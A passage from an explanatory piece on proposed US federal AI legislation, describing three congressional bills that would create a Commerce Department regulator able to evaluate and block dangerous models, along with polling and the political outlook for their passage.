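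None of these measures would restrict what an AI company can build or release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published on December 4 by the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress that would. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The proposals would not override stronger state laws, and none had become law.

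Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. Of the three, it responds most directly to polls in which most Americans say AI is moving too fast, but only one Republican had backed it.

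The votes against data centers are a poor guide to whether these bills will pass, because most objections to data centers are practical and a rule about dangerous models would not address them. The AP-NORC poll is more relevant because it found that most adults wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but it doesn't show how many of them would vote against a member of Congress who did nothing about it.

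The Massachusetts researchers argue that the election gives Democrats a reason to put AI regulation on their agenda. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can veto what they pass. Any of the three proposals that hasn't passed by then will have to start again in the new Congress.
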